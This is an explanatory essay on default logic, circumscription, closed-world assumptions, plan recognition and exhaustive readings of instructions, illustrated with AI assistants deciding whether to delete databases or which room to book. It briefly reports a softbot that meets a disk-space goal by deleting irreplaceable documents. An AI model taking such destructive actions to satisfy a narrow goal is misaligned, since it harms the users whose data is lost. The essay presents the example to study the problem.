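An assistant that accepts whatever holds in every extension would then accept any statement, since there is no extension in which the statement fails. It should first check that an extension exists. Reiter proved that one always does if every default is "normal", meaning that β and γ are the same statement, as in the rule about disposable databases.

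### Two defaults and one meeting

Suppose a manager writes, "Book a room for Thursday's board meeting." Her AI assistant has two default rules: Thursday meetings take place in Room 4, and board meetings take place in the boardroom. It also has a strict rule that a meeting has only one room.

If the system applies the Thursday default first, it concludes that the meeting is in Room 4. It then can't apply the board-meeting default, because placing the meeting in the boardroom would contradict that conclusion. If it applies the board-meeting default first, it concludes that the meeting is in the boardroom and can't apply the Thursday default. The theory therefore has two extensions, one for each room.

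Reiter saw default reasoning as choosing one extension and reasoning within it until new information forces a change. An assistant built this way books one of the rooms. If it doesn't mention that there was a choice, the manager sees only a confirmation, and the choice of room may depend only on the order in which a programmer listed the defaults. She can easily correct a wrong room if she notices before Thursday. If the conflict were between "delete idle test databases" and "keep whatever the finance team owns", a mistaken deletion would be much harder to undo.

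Hanks and McDermott accept a conclusion only if it is in every extension, an approach that others call sceptical. If both rooms are at head office, a sceptical assistant can conclude that the meeting is at head office and tell visitors which building to go to, but it cannot pick a room. It could ask the user which room is meant. Reiter also gave a procedure for testing whether a statement belongs to at least one extension. An assistant using only that test would answer yes whether it was asked if the meeting is in Room 4 or if it is in the boardroom.

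The sceptical assistant still assumes that the meeting is in Room 4 or the boardroom, since this holds in both extensions, and so it rules out a hotel. McCarthy discusses a similar case of Reiter's, in which people normally live in the same city as their spouse and in the same city as their employer. One man's wife lives in Vancouver and his employer is in Toronto. Circumscription puts him in one of the two cities, but McCarthy points out that the conflict makes it more likely that he lives in neither. Likewise, a board that meets on an unusual day may well be meeting somewhere unusual. The assistant would do better to ask "Where is it?" and mention the two rooms as suggestions.

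If the first default had covered all meetings, not just Thursday ones, most people would expect the narrower rule about board meetings to win. Reiter's basic logic does not give it priority, so the theory would still have two extensions. Whoever writes the rules can add an exception, "all meetings except board meetings", which is how McCarthy stops a general rule that things don't fly from applying to birds. He also sketched prioritised circumscription, in which the system minimises exceptions to the narrower rule before exceptions to the broader one, but in the 1985 version he had not yet worked out a general way to state the priorities. Priorities of this kind would not settle the original request, because neither "Thursday meetings" nor "board meetings" is a special case of the other.

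### The Yale shooting problem

Circumscription can also give the wrong answer when no two rules of thumb seem to conflict. Hanks and McDermott, at Yale, found a simple case while studying the frame problem, the difficulty of stating everything that an action leaves unchanged. Eating breakfast doesn't put anyone to sleep or change the colour of the walls, and nobody could write down all such facts. McCarthy had proposed a single rule that a fact stays true after an event unless it is abnormal with respect to that event. Minimising abnormality should then leave everything else unchanged.

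Hanks and McDermott tested the proposal on a scenario in which a person is alive at time 0 and someone loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at the person. Under the scenario's rules, loading makes the gun loaded, and firing a loaded gun kills the person. The death counts as an abnormality because the fact "alive" stops being true. The rules include no exceptions for waiting.

| Time | Event just before | Intended model | Unintended model |
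|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Alive | Alive |
| 1 | Load | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun loaded |
| 2 | Wait | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, **gun not loaded** |
| 3 | Shoot | **Dead** | Alive |

The bold entries mark the abnormalities, and each model has only one. In the intended model it is the death, while in the unintended model it is the gun becoming unloaded during the wait. The shot then kills nobody, so there is no second abnormality.

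Both models are minimal. The gun is loaded at time 1. If it is still loaded at time 2, the shot causes an abnormality, and if it is not, the wait causes one. Every model therefore contains at least one abnormality. These two models contain exactly one each, and neither model's set of abnormalities is a subset of the other's. Only conclusions that hold in both models follow from circumscription, so the only one about the person at time 3 is "alive or dead".

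Default logic has the same problem, as does a third logic that McDermott had helped to develop. The theory contains only one kind of default, "assume this is not abnormal", but applying it to one event can rule out applying it to another. If we reason forward in time, we assume that waiting leaves the gun loaded and deduce that the person dies, which is abnormal. If we reason backward, we assume that the person survives the shot and deduce that something abnormal happened to the gun.

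This could lead an assistant to miss a danger. Suppose an agent plans to switch a cleanup script from trial mode, which only lists databases, to live mode, which deletes them, then wait an hour and run the script. If beta is on the script's list, it should be deleted. But McCarthy's rule also allows a second minimal model, in which the script reverts to trial mode during the hour and beta survives. If the agent's safety check blocks only plans that provably destroy data, it will allow this plan.

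Yoav Shoham's repair compares models in time order and prefers those in which abnormalities happen as late as possible, which he called chronologically minimal. During the wait, the unintended model has an abnormality and the intended model has none, so the repair selects the intended model, in which the person dies. Vladimir Lifschitz reached a similar result with pointwise circumscription, which minimises abnormality one case at a time, in an order specified by whoever writes the rules.

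Hanks and McDermott objected that if several years passed between the wait and the shot, it would be reasonable to think that the gun was no longer loaded. The preference for late abnormalities also works badly for explaining the past. If a user saved a file on Monday and finds it missing on Friday, the preference implies that the file vanished just before she looked.

Their broader complaint was that the people who write the rules start with the answer they want and then look for a version of circumscription that produces it. They concluded that "no one really wants to know what follows from circumscription axioms". That is too strong for small sets of rules. In the database example, one choice of roles yields the unexpected conclusion that no job reads beta, and an engineer would want to know that before letting the assistant delete anything. Their complaint does apply to the choice of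 roles, which has to come from knowledge of the task.

### When circumscription is consistent

Circumscription can turn a consistent theory into a contradictory one. Suppose there are infinitely many days, and a theory contains two statements: some day is abnormal, and the day after an abnormal day is also abnormal. Suppose the abnormal days begin on day 10. Both statements would still hold if they began on day 11, with one fewer abnormal day. The set can always be made smaller in this way, so there is no minimal model, and the circumscription formula has no solution.

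Etherington, Mercer and Reiter proved in 1985 that this cannot happen to a consistent universal theory, meaning one whose statements all have the form "for all x, ..." and never claim that something unnamed exists. The statement that some day is abnormal makes such a claim, but the three statements about the databases do not, so an assistant can circumscribe them safely. Circumscription is also safe if the assistant has only finitely many objects to consider, since it can then remove only finitely many abnormalities.

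Researchers also tried restricting circumscription so that it could never produce a contradiction. Besnard, Mercer and Moinard (1989), in *The importance of open and recursive circumscription*, showed that one such restriction, "closed nonrecursive" circumscription, is too weak because it misses conclusions in some important theories where ordinary circumscription is consistent and yields them all. Someone building an assistant would therefore do better to check the form of the rules than to adopt this weaker logic.

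### What it cannot derive

The 1985 paper also contains two negative results about McCarthy's original version, which minimises one property and holds all the others fixed. Etherington, Mercer and Reiter proved that this version cannot reproduce the usual kind of default reasoning. In the third row of the table above, for example, "disposable" is fixed, so the system can make beta abnormal but cannot make it disposable, and the rule of thumb never produces a conclusion about deletion. McCarthy's later version avoids this result by letting other properties vary, which also lets the assistant assume away a job.

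They also proved that the original version yields no new information about which names refer to the same thing, so an assistant cannot use it to conclude that "beta" is not an alias for gamma. McCarthy acknowledged the difficulty and proposed a workaround in which the theory describes names instead of objects and minimises the relation "these names refer to the same object". One drawback, which he called awkward, is that the theory must then avoid functions whose values are the objects themselves. It is simpler for an assistant about to delete something by name to look up what the name refers to.

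### When it agrees with the closed-world rule

*Closed-world databases and circumscription* (Lifschitz, 1985) showed that Reiter's closed-world rule is equivalent to the special case of circumscription that minimises every property. The equivalence holds if the list of objects is complete, different names refer to different objects, and the closed-world rule does not contradict the theory.

Under these conditions, the only situation the closed-world rule allows is also the only minimal model. For an ordinary inventory, then, an assistant gains nothing by minimising every property. It can look up entries and treat missing ones as false, which takes less computation.

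The two methods differ when the closed-world rule fails, as it does for the note "Report A or report B was superseded". McCarthy gives an example of the same form in *The Formalism of Circumscription*. If we know only that A is a block or B is a block, circumscription lets us conclude that either A is the only block or B is. Applied to the note, it implies that exactly one report was superseded. Minker's rule does not support that conclusion. If the user asks how many reports need replacing, an assistant that uses circumscription will answer "one", even if both were superseded.

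Circumscription can also be stronger than Clark's completed database, which reads "if" as "if and only if". Reiter (1982) proved in *Circumscription Implies Predicate Completion (Sometimes)* that circumscribing a property implies its completed definition when the theory is Horn in that property. The reverse does not hold. For the two mirrored databases, the completed definitions allow both to be in use, but circumscription rules this out because the theory would still hold if neither were.

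### How hard the conclusions are to compute

Even when the theory is consistent and the roles are right, working out the conclusions can take too long. In ordinary propositional logic, which only joins whole statements with "and", "or" and "not", a single counterexample shows that a conclusion does not follow, and a program can check a proposed counterexample quickly. With circumscription, the counterexample must also be a minimal model, so the program has to rule out every model with fewer abnormalities, which can itself require a large search.

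Eiter and Gottlob proved in 1993 that deciding whether a conclusion follows from a propositional circumscription is Π₂ᵖ-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem in the class Π₂ᵖ. Problems in this class involve one search inside another. Most researchers believe, though nobody has proved, that Π₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than ordinary propositional deduction and would remain hard even for a computer that could answer any question of propositional deduction in a single step.

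Gottlob had found the same complexity for propositional default logic in 1992. Deciding whether a statement holds in every extension is also Π₂ᵖ-complete. Deciding whether any extension exists, or whether a statement holds in at least one, is complete for the complementary class, Σ₂ᵖ.

These results help explain why a designer might build the assistant that silently picks a room. If all its defaults are normal, the assistant can build one extension by applying them one at a time, checking each for consistency with the facts and conclusions it already has. Each check may be hard, but the number of checks stays manageable. To accept only what all extensions share, the assistant may have to consider a number of extensions that doubles with each independent conflict between two defaults, so ten conflicts can produce 1,024 extensions.

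The results describe the worst case, and many practical rule sets are far easier. The database rules use only one-place properties, such as "is a test database", and no functions. McCarthy notes that circumscription reduces to a first-order formula in such cases. With "read by a job" fixed, for example, it reduces to "a database is abnormal if and only if a scheduled job reads it", which an assistant can check by reading the schedule. Doherty and colleagues' efficient method for local closed-world reasoning relies on a similar reduction and permits limited use of "not" and "or". For a broader range of theories, *Query Answering in Circumscriptive and Closed-World Theories* gives a procedure that always reaches an answer eventually.

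An assistant usually has a time limit, however, and may run out of time while it is still searching for a reason to treat beta as abnormal. An unfinished search does not show that no such reason exists. If the assistant applies the default anyway, it deletes beta because its search was slow, and this will happen more often as the set of rules grows. It should instead record beta's status as unknown.

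## Inferring the user's goal from a list of known goals

An engineer who says "Delete the test databases nobody uses" may want to cut the storage bill or just tidy a list. An assistant can try to infer her goal from what she says and does, a task researchers call plan recognition. This is the reverse of planning, which starts with a goal and looks for steps that achieve it. Many plan recognition systems rely on a plan library, a list of the goals people may have and the steps that serve each. If the user's real goal is missing from the library, the system may infer another goal that fits the steps it has seen.

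Kautz (1991), in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation*, set out in logic what a system has to assume to infer a person's goal from a list of known goals. He dealt with "keyhole" recognition, in which the observer watches someone who makes no effort to be understood. He also assumed that the person makes no mistakes and that the observer knows every plan the person could be following.

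### A gun, a bank and four known plans

Kautz's plan library is an event hierarchy. It treats plans and actions alike as events and links them in two ways. An event can be a kind of another event, as making spaghetti is a kind of making noodles, or it can be a part of one, as boiling is a part of making a pasta dish. Events that are not part of anything larger are called End events, and they play the role of goals. One of Kautz's examples has four:

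| Goal | Steps |
|---|---|
| Go hiking | Go to the woods |
| Hunt | Get a gun, go to the woods |
| Rob a bank | Get a gun, go to a bank |
| Cash a cheque | Go to a bank |

Suppose the observer sees someone get a gun. In the library, every robbery includes getting a gun, but there is no rule that everyone who gets a gun is pursuing a goal on the list, so the observer can't infer the person's goal by ordinary deduction. One could add a rule that anyone who gets a gun and goes to a bank is robbing it, but the observer would then recognise the plan only after seeing every step, too late to predict anything. The rule would also be wrong about someone who cashes a cheque on the way to a hunt.

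Kautz instead adds four assumptions:

- **Exhaustiveness.** The listed kinds of an event are the only kinds. If the library knows marinara, Alfredo and pesto, a sauce that is neither Alfredo nor pesto must be marinara.
- **Disjointness.** Two kinds of event don't overlap unless the library lists something that is both. A pasta dish is therefore not a meat dish, until somebody adds meat ravioli.
- **Component/use.** Any event that is not itself a goal is a step in one of the listed plans that use it.
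- **Fewest goals.** The person is pursuing as few separate goals as the observations allow.

Kautz proved that the first three assumptions amount to circumscribing the hierarchy. The preference for the fewest goals is stronger than circumscription. Circumscription would not favour "a robbery" over "a hunt and a trip to cash a cheque", because the first is not a subset of the second, but Kautz's rule favours the robbery because it is one goal rather than two.

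Now suppose the observer sees the person get a gun and go to a bank. The argument runs as follows:

1. The person got a gun, so they are hunting or robbing a bank (component/use).
2. The person went to a bank, so they are cashing a cheque or robbing a bank (component/use).
3. One goal can account for both steps, so there is only one (fewest goals).
4. A single event cannot be both a hunt and a robbery, a hunt and a cheque-cashing, or a robbery and a cheque-cashing (disjointness).
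5. The person is therefore robbing a bank.

If the observer already knows that the person is not robbing a bank, no single goal explains the person's actions. The system then allows two goals and deduces that the person is going hunting and cashing a cheque.

### The guard who is not in the library

Suppose the person is a security guard who collects a gun and goes to the bank to start a shift. The library contains no plan for guard duty, so the system concludes by the same argument that the guard is a robber. This conclusion is a deduction, true in every situation the system's assumptions allow, rather than a guess at the most likely explanation. Each step of the proof is valid, but the premises wrongly omit guard duty from the possible reasons for getting a gun or going to a bank.

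If the designer adds "start a guard's shift" to the library with the same two steps, both premises gain an alternative. There is still only one goal, but it could now be either a robbery or a shift, so the system has to withdraw its conclusion. Kautz expected this and wrote, "If the hierarchy is enlarged, the assumptions must be revised."

Without that addition, the guard can't easily correct the system. If he tells it that he is not robbing the bank, it concludes that he is going hunting and cashing a cheque, both of which are also wrong. Kautz suggests handling people's mistakes with an extra End event called Error, which has a version for each action. That wouldn't help the guard either, because explaining his behaviour as errors takes two End events, while explaining it as a robbery takes only one.

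The preference for the fewest goals can also mislead a system whose library is complete. If a hunter carrying his gun stops at a bank to cash a cheque, the system may take him for a robber, because robbery is one goal and hunting and cashing a cheque are two. Adding plans to the library would not fix this error, since both of his goals are already in it.

Kautz assumed complete knowledge for a practical reason. A system could try to recognise unfamiliar plans by building them itself, linking the effects of one action to the preconditions of the next, but it could build infinitely many. He therefore kept the assumption "until we have developed methods of controlling the combinatorial problem". He did not claim that people have only the goals a designer thought of, and he recommended the method for stereotyped behaviour, where a designer can list in advance every way of achieving a goal.

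It is hard to know when a list of goals is complete. Kautz applied his theory of plan recognition to a computer's file commands, with a library of two goals, renaming a file and modifying one. A user can rename a file with the move command, or by copying it and deleting the original. To modify a file, the user makes a backup copy, edits the original and deletes the backup. If the user copies foo to bar, copies jack to sprat and then deletes foo, the system concludes that she is renaming foo to bar and either renaming or modifying jack. Kautz suggests that a helpful system might recommend the move command to someone who often renames files the long way. But if she is testing her backups, and deleted foo in order to restore it from bar, the system would still deduce that she is renaming foo. Following its advice to use the move command would skip the copying she wanted to test.

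*Assimilation in Plan Recognition via Truth Maintenance with Reduced Redundancy* (1990) describes the assumption of a complete plan library as "a form of the closed world assumption" and says that systems relying on it "simply fail" when they encounter a new plan. But the failure is visible only if no listed plan accounts for the observed actions, as when somebody fetches a ladder and no plan in the library uses one. If the steps of an unlisted plan also fit a listed one, the system infers the listed plan and gives no sign of the error. The paper proposes supplying new plans on demand and repairing the system's current explanations to include them, but somebody must first notice that a plan is missing.

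### When the user knows more than the system

In conversation, the user's next question may reveal that something is missing. Carberry (1986), in *User Models*, studied systems that answer questions by inferring what the user is trying to do, and found that earlier ones made four assumptions:

1. The user may not know everything about the task, but has no false beliefs about it.
2. The user never asks about a part of the task that lies outside the system's knowledge. Carberry identifies this as Reiter's closed-world assumption.
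3. What the user tells the system is correct and not misleading.
4. The plan that the system has inferred so far is an unfinished version of the plan the user actually has.

A system built on these assumptions never allows for the possibility that it has misunderstood the user. Carberry distinguished four ways in which the plan it infers can differ from the user's. In this table, the engineer wants to move the test databases to cheaper storage.

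| Mismatch | What the system believes she wants |
|---|---|
| Erroneous | To shut down the whole project |
| Overly specialised | To move them to cheaper storage with one particular provider, though she has not chosen one |
| Overly generalised | To save money somehow, though she thinks she has made herself clear |
| Knowledge-limited | To delete them, because the system does not know that cheaper storage exists |

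Carberry does not count an incomplete belief about the user's goal as a mismatch. If the engineer has so far said only that she is reorganising the databases, and the system believes only that, the engineer would agree with the belief, though it is incomplete.

Her main example of a knowledge-limited mismatch is a conversation about Kermit, a program for transferring files. A user wants to move files between a Vax computer and a PC. The system recommends Kermit and explains that the computing centre will give a copy to anyone who brings a floppy disk. The user then asks how late the University Bookstore is open.

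The system has no information about where to buy floppy disks. Its library contains a plan for buying a textbook, which involves going to a bookstore during opening hours, so a system that assumed its library was complete would infer that the user now wants a textbook. Carberry argues that such an abrupt change of subject, with no signal from the user, should lead the system to look for a connection to the disk. In her example, the system classifies textbooks and floppy disks as items for educational use. Because the bookstore sells many other items of that kind, the system infers that the store may sell disks too. Buying a disk there would give the user what they need to get Kermit.

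Carberry suggests a reply that gives the closing time, states that the system has no information on whether the shop sells floppy disks, and adds that the shop is probably worth trying. The closing time alone would answer the question, but the user might then think the system had confirmed the plan.

This worked because the system lacked only one fact, that a particular shop sold disks. It already had the information that the user needed a disk, and it had representations of the shop, disks and a category that covered both. None of this would have helped it recognise a goal it had no representation of, such as the guard's.

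Carberry also wanted the system to record its reasons for including each part of the inferred plan, so that it could question the least certain parts first. In one example, a caller to a radio programme asks about opening an individual retirement account, a US savings scheme. The adviser assumes by default that he has no pension at work, and tells him that he can have an account. When the caller sounds confused, the adviser states that assumption and learns that his employer does offer a pension, which made him ineligible under the rules of the time. Carberry holds that conclusions from default rules deserve less trust than what the user said outright. She based her proposals on transcripts of conversations between people, and reports no trial of a system that follows them.

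### Probabilities over a closed list

Kautz's theory ignores how common each goal is, even though most people would think robbery an unlikely reason to visit a bank. *A New Model of Plan Recognition* (Goldman, Geib and Miller, 2013) uses probabilities instead. In its example, an operator on a space station opens an access panel and starts a generator, which could begin a plan to increase the power supply or to produce more oxygen. If time passes and the operator does not start the oxygen generator, the model raises the probability that the goal is to increase the power supply. If the oxygen level has just dropped, it raises the probability that the goal is to produce oxygen.

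The model still chooses from a library of goals. If the operator only wants to test the oxygen generator, and that goal isn't in the library, then the longer the generator stays off, the higher the probability the model assigns to the operator wanting more power. Kautz had noted that a Bayesian analysis implicitly makes the same closed-world assumption, because it takes its hypotheses to be disjoint and exhaustive. The probabilities of the listed goals must add up to 100%, so when one falls, another must rise.

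The effect can be large. Suppose an assistant considers two goals for the engineer, cutting the storage bill and tidying the list, and gives each a prior probability of 50%. In fact she is preparing to move to a new hosting company, which is not on its list. Each thing she does has a probability of 0.02 if she is cutting costs, 0.01 if she is tidying up and 0.5 if she is moving. These probabilities are called likelihoods. If the observations are independent once the goal is given, then after five of them the probability of cost-cutting is

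0.5 × 0.02⁵ / (0.5 × 0.02⁵ + 0.5 × 0.01⁵) = 32/33 ≈ 97%

Cost-cutting explains her behaviour badly but better than tidying does, and the calculation compares only these two goals. Suppose the designer adds a third goal, "other", with a prior of 1% and the correct likelihood of 0.5, and splits the remaining 99% equally between the two listed goals.

| Observations | Cutting costs, closed list | Cutting costs, with "other" | "Other" |
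|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 49.5% | 1% |
| 1 | 67% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 80% | 7% | 91% |
| 5 | 97% | Under 0.01% | Over 99.99% |

Even a small prior for "other" reverses the result after two observations. Leaving a goal off the list gives it a prior of zero, and no evidence can then raise its probability.

### Where a likelihood for "other" could come from

The designer got the right answer here by using the likelihood of the real goal, which a designer would not normally know. "Other" is not a goal, so it predicts nothing in particular. Its likelihood is an average over all the unlisted goals, weighted by how probable each one is:

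P(observation | other) = Σ P(goal | other) × P(observation | goal)

A designer who can't list the goals can't calculate this sum. The designer could instead treat all actions as equally likely under "other". If there are 100 possible actions, each gets a likelihood of 0.01. That is lower than the 0.02 for cutting costs, so the probability of "other" falls from 1% to about 0.06% after five observations, and the assistant is as confident in the wrong goal as before.

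Past records would give a better estimate if they show how often users had unlisted goals and what those users did, but they can't cover a goal nobody has had before. A designer could also replace "other" with specific guesses, most of which may be wrong. Suppose there are ten equally likely guesses, of which only the real goal makes the engineer's actions possible. Their combined probability then rises more slowly at first, to about 3% after one observation, but it reaches 50% after two and 97% after three. So many of the guesses can be wrong as long as one is the real goal or close to it.

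In an assistance game, a person and a machine work towards the person's goal, which only the person knows. Designers typically specify the possible goals in advance, as Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) note in *Open-Universe Assistance Games*. In their version, a language model guesses the person's goals, and the set of goals can change during the conversation. A shopper might begin with "buy cake ingredients", refine it to "buy vanilla cake ingredients for 12", and add "don't buy dairy" when the assistant asks about other requirements.

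A method called GOOD has the language model propose sets of goals after each round of dialogue and discard those that no longer fit. In one version, the model also compares pairs of candidates and judges which is more likely given the conversation. A win or a loss counts for two points and a tie for one, and the program uses the points to estimate each candidate's win rate. It acts on a candidate if the estimate is at least 85% and its variance is at most 2%.

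This threshold is low, since three wins with no losses or ties are enough to pass it. A win rate also compares candidates only with each other, so the least bad of several wrong goals could do well. GOOD partly guards against this by letting the language model judge both candidates unlikely, which counts as a loss for both. But the same model proposed the candidates, so it may not detect that the correct goal is missing.

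Ma and colleagues compared GOOD with an agent that read the whole conversation. With GPT-4.1-mini, the pairwise version of GOOD raised the average score from 76% to 80% on grocery shopping and from 32% to 66% on tasks for a simulated household robot. Human raters, who judged a subset of the runs, saw gains of about 10 and 20 points. The users were simulated from ten shopping profiles and four household profiles. The results therefore show that keeping an explicit list of goals helps, but they don't measure how often the list contains what a real person wants.

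### What the user thinks goes without saying

In the Kermit conversation, the user knew something that the system did not, but a goal can also go unstated when the system knows something that the user does not. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2026) describes a tourist who asks an agent for a route to an art museum. The tourist doesn't know about the metro and expects to travel above ground, across the river and through the city centre, which he wants to see. He doesn't mention the centre because he thinks every route goes through it. The agent knows about the metro and plans an underground route that skips the centre. The route leads to the museum, but the agent has treated the stated goal as everything the tourist wanted.

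Tulli and colleagues look for such omissions in what they call bottlenecks, places or situations that every path to the goal must pass through. The agent finds the bottlenecks under each view of the world that the user might hold, and treats them all as things the user may want. It then looks for a plan that includes as many as possible, and asks about those it can't include. In a maze with 64 positions, the agent asked an average of 3.2 questions, compared with 11.6 for an agent that asked about every bottleneck. In another layout of the same size, the method saved no questions.

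The method can consider every set of beliefs that its description of the world can express, so the designer doesn't have to guess exactly what the tourist believes. But it still depends on a closed list of places and situations. If the agent's map has no entry for the city centre, the centre can't be a bottleneck and the agent will never ask about it. The method also doesn't look for preferences that the user left out for other reasons, such as a dislike of tunnels that they didn't think to mention.

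### How often models find the intended task

Language models don't need a plan library and can name goals that no designer listed, but they may not find the right one. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, Dai, He and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on what they call task alignment, working out which task the user intends before starting it. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a mathematical model of acting step by step when part of the situation is hidden, in this case the user's task.

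Dai and colleagues took fully specified tasks in shopping, professional work and computer commands, and had a language model play a user who starts with a vague request. For example, when the task is to buy a particular toy excavator, the user says "I need something to keep him busy". The assistant can talk to the user for up to 15 turns and decides when it has enough information to begin. After each turn, in a separate conversation, it ranks 15 candidate tasks, one of which is correct.

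When the assistants decided to begin, they ranked the correct task first 22% of the time in shopping, 28% in professional work and 32% with computer commands, averaged across the models. Random guessing would be correct about 7% of the time. The best result for any model was 61%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro on computer commands. The models ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, so they may do better with more reasoning.

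These figures are hard to translate into everyday use because the model chooses from a list of candidates. The list makes the test easier because it always includes the right task, and a real user supplies no such list. It also makes the test harder, because the wrong candidates in shopping were products from the same Amazon search. A user might be content with several of them, so a model that misses the exact product has not necessarily misunderstood the goal.

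*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) measures the finished work on 64 software and research tasks. When frontier models were given only part of the requirements and had to infer the rest from the project, they scored 56% to 81% as high as they did with full instructions on the software tasks, but only 30% to 66% as high on the research tasks.

Dai and colleagues also had 50 people take the assistant's place in a shopping test with more concrete opening requests. The people found the right product 48% of the time, compared with 37% for the best model and about 25% for the median model. The test covered only five products, and results varied widely between them. Almost every model beat the people at identifying the right dog treats, but only one ever found the right travel mug.

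When the models read conversations that people had conducted, their median accuracy rose to 49.5%. Given the same evidence, they could choose from the list about as well as people could. They had trouble getting that evidence themselves, and some made little attempt to. GPT-5.4, for example, typically began work after one or two turns.

Training can make a model less confident in its wrong answers. Dai and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train the small model Qwen3.5-9B on the shopping task. The share of conversations in which it was confident and wrong fell from 53% to 19%, while its accuracy rose only from 15% to 24%. "Confident" means that it concentrated its scores on a few of the 15 candidates. The right product is always among the 15, so the training gives the model no practice at recognising when none of them fits.

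## What an instruction's silence is taken to mean

Requests can omit wishes as well as facts, and an assistant is often right to assume that people don't want what they didn't ask for. A manager who writes "Invite Ana and Ben to the budget meeting" expects the assistant to invite only those two, even though she never said to leave Carla out. She also wouldn't want it to ask her about each of the other employees.

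Linguists call this way of reading a list exhaustive interpretation. Schulz and van Rooij (2005), in *Pragmatic Meaning and Non-monotonic Reasoning*, studied it in answers to questions. When Ann asks who passed an exam and Bob replies "John and Mary", Ann normally concludes that nobody else passed. Bob's answer doesn't logically imply this, but Ann assumes that anyone he didn't name didn't pass, much as Reiter's traveller concludes that an unlisted flight doesn't exist.

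### The smallest list that fits

Groenendijk and Stokhof proposed in 1984 that the hearer takes the property in the question to apply to as few things as the answer allows. Johan van Benthem noticed in 1989 that this is close to McCarthy's circumscription. Schulz and van Rooij build on the connection and define exhaustive interpretation through minimal models. For an answer A to a question about a property P,

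exh(A, P) = {w : A is true in w, and there is no v in which A is true and v <ₚ w}

Here v and w are situations. The expression v <ₚ w means that they agree on everything except P, and that the things with property P in v are a proper subset of those in w.

The definition applies to the manager's request if P is "the manager wants this person at the meeting". With Ana, Ben and Carla as the candidates, two situations fit her words: she wants Ana and Ben, or she wants all three. The definition keeps only the first, because fewer people satisfy P in it. If she then writes "and Carla", the first situation no longer fits her words, and the assistant has to withdraw its conclusion that she doesn't want Carla there.

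Small differences in wording change what a hearer takes to be ruled out. "Invite three engineers" normally rules out a fourth, while "invite at least three engineers" does not, though both suggest that only engineers should come. The basic definition misses this difference because, on the standard account, both phrases are true in the same situations. To capture it, Schulz and van Rooij track the group that the phrase introduces and compare only situations that share that group. "At least three" can introduce a group of four, and no situation with fewer invitees contains that group, so four engineers remain possible.

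### What the question was for

Sometimes a hearer should not treat an answer as a complete list. If someone with an unlit cigarette asks who has a light and hears "John", she doesn't conclude that nobody else has one. Similarly, if an assistant asks an engineer "Who can approve this deletion?" and she answers "Priya", whether this rules out her colleague Omar depends on why the assistant asked.

Schulz and van Rooij make this precise by ranking situations according to how useful it would be to learn about them. The value of a piece of information p is

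UV(p) = max P(q | p) − max P(q)

where q ranges over the possibilities that the questioner wants to decide between. Suppose there are three equally likely situations, in which Priya alone, Omar alone or both can approve. An assistant that needs one approver wants to know of somebody who can approve. An assistant that is compiling a register wants to know exactly who can.

| Purpose | Best probability beforehand | Gain from "Priya can" | Gain from "both can" | Conclusion about Omar |
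|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find one approver | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | None |
| Compile a register | 1/3 | 1/6 | 2/3 | He cannot approve |

In the first case, neither situation counts as smaller, so the answer has only its literal meaning. In the second, "Priya alone" counts as smaller than "both", so the assistant keeps "Priya alone" and rules Omar out. An assistant that copied the answer from the first conversation into the register would wrongly record that Omar has no authority.

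What a hearer can conclude also depends on how much she assumes the speaker knows. Schulz and van Rooij start from the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that a cooperative speaker gives the most relevant information he has. From this alone, Ann can conclude only that Bob doesn't *know* of anyone else who passed. To conclude that nobody else did, she must also assume that Bob is well informed. Schulz and van Rooij therefore have the hearer assume that the speaker is as well informed as is compatible with his being cooperative. They show that, for simple answers without background information, this leads to the same conclusions as minimal models.

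Competence helps explain why the same rule works for the guest list and fails for beta. The manager is the authority on whom she wants to invite, so her list is complete in the way a local closed-world assumption requires. The engineer may know her own wishes better than anyone, but she is not an authority on which jobs read beta. She also knows only the wishes she has thought about, and she may never have considered the backups.

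### Nothing more to do, and nothing more allowed

Treating a request as complete can mean assuming either that nothing else is required or that nothing else is allowed. Schwager's *Exhaustive Imperatives* analyses the first assumption. If A says that to get into a good university you must have a lot of money, B can reply "Really? And that's all?" because B took A to mean that there are no other requirements. The reply would make no sense if A had said "you must, for example, have a lot of money".

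"For example" can also turn a command into a suggestion. Schwager points out that "For example, don't buy any cigarettes" gives one option among several when it answers a question about how to save money, but one requirement among several when the question is how to stop smoking.

The second kind of closure sets an upper limit. Thomas (2021), in *Taking stock of theories of the imperative*, contrasts two uses of "just take one". When few strawberries are left, it means to take at most one. But a host who says it while pressing strawberries on a reluctant guest is asking the guest to take at least one, and the guest may take several.

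"Invite Ana and Ben" covers both what the assistant has to do and what the user cares about in the task, but "free up some disk space" covers only what the assistant has to do. The assistant may stop once there is enough space, but it can't conclude that the user doesn't care what else happens to the disk.

### Goals that name only what must change

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, describe a softbot told to bring disk use below 90%. It succeeds by deleting irreplaceable LaTeX documents that nobody had backed up. In their other example, a construction robot fills a pothole as instructed but leaves its steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway.

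Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, had already worked out how little a goal tells a planner. On their definition, g is a goal if, for every way r that everything else could be,

(g, r) is at least as good as (not g, r)

whenever both outcomes are possible. A goal is therefore a preference "all else being equal". Suppose the only other thing that matters on this disk is a student's thesis.

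| | Thesis kept | Thesis deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Disk below 90% | A | B |
| Disk above 90% | C | D |

The planner can infer from the goal of freeing space that A is at least as good as C, and that B is at least as good as D. It cannot infer how A compares with B, or B with C. A planner that checks only whether it has reached the goal treats A and B as equally good and prefers B to C, but the request supports neither judgement. Wellman and Doyle note that achieving a goal does not necessarily make things better overall, since it may have bad consequences for something else.

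They also point out that a goal may hold only in certain circumstances. If someone wants to wear a raincoat only when it rains, "stay dry" expresses the wish better than "wear a raincoat". Similarly, "cut the storage bill" may express the engineer's wish better than "delete the databases".

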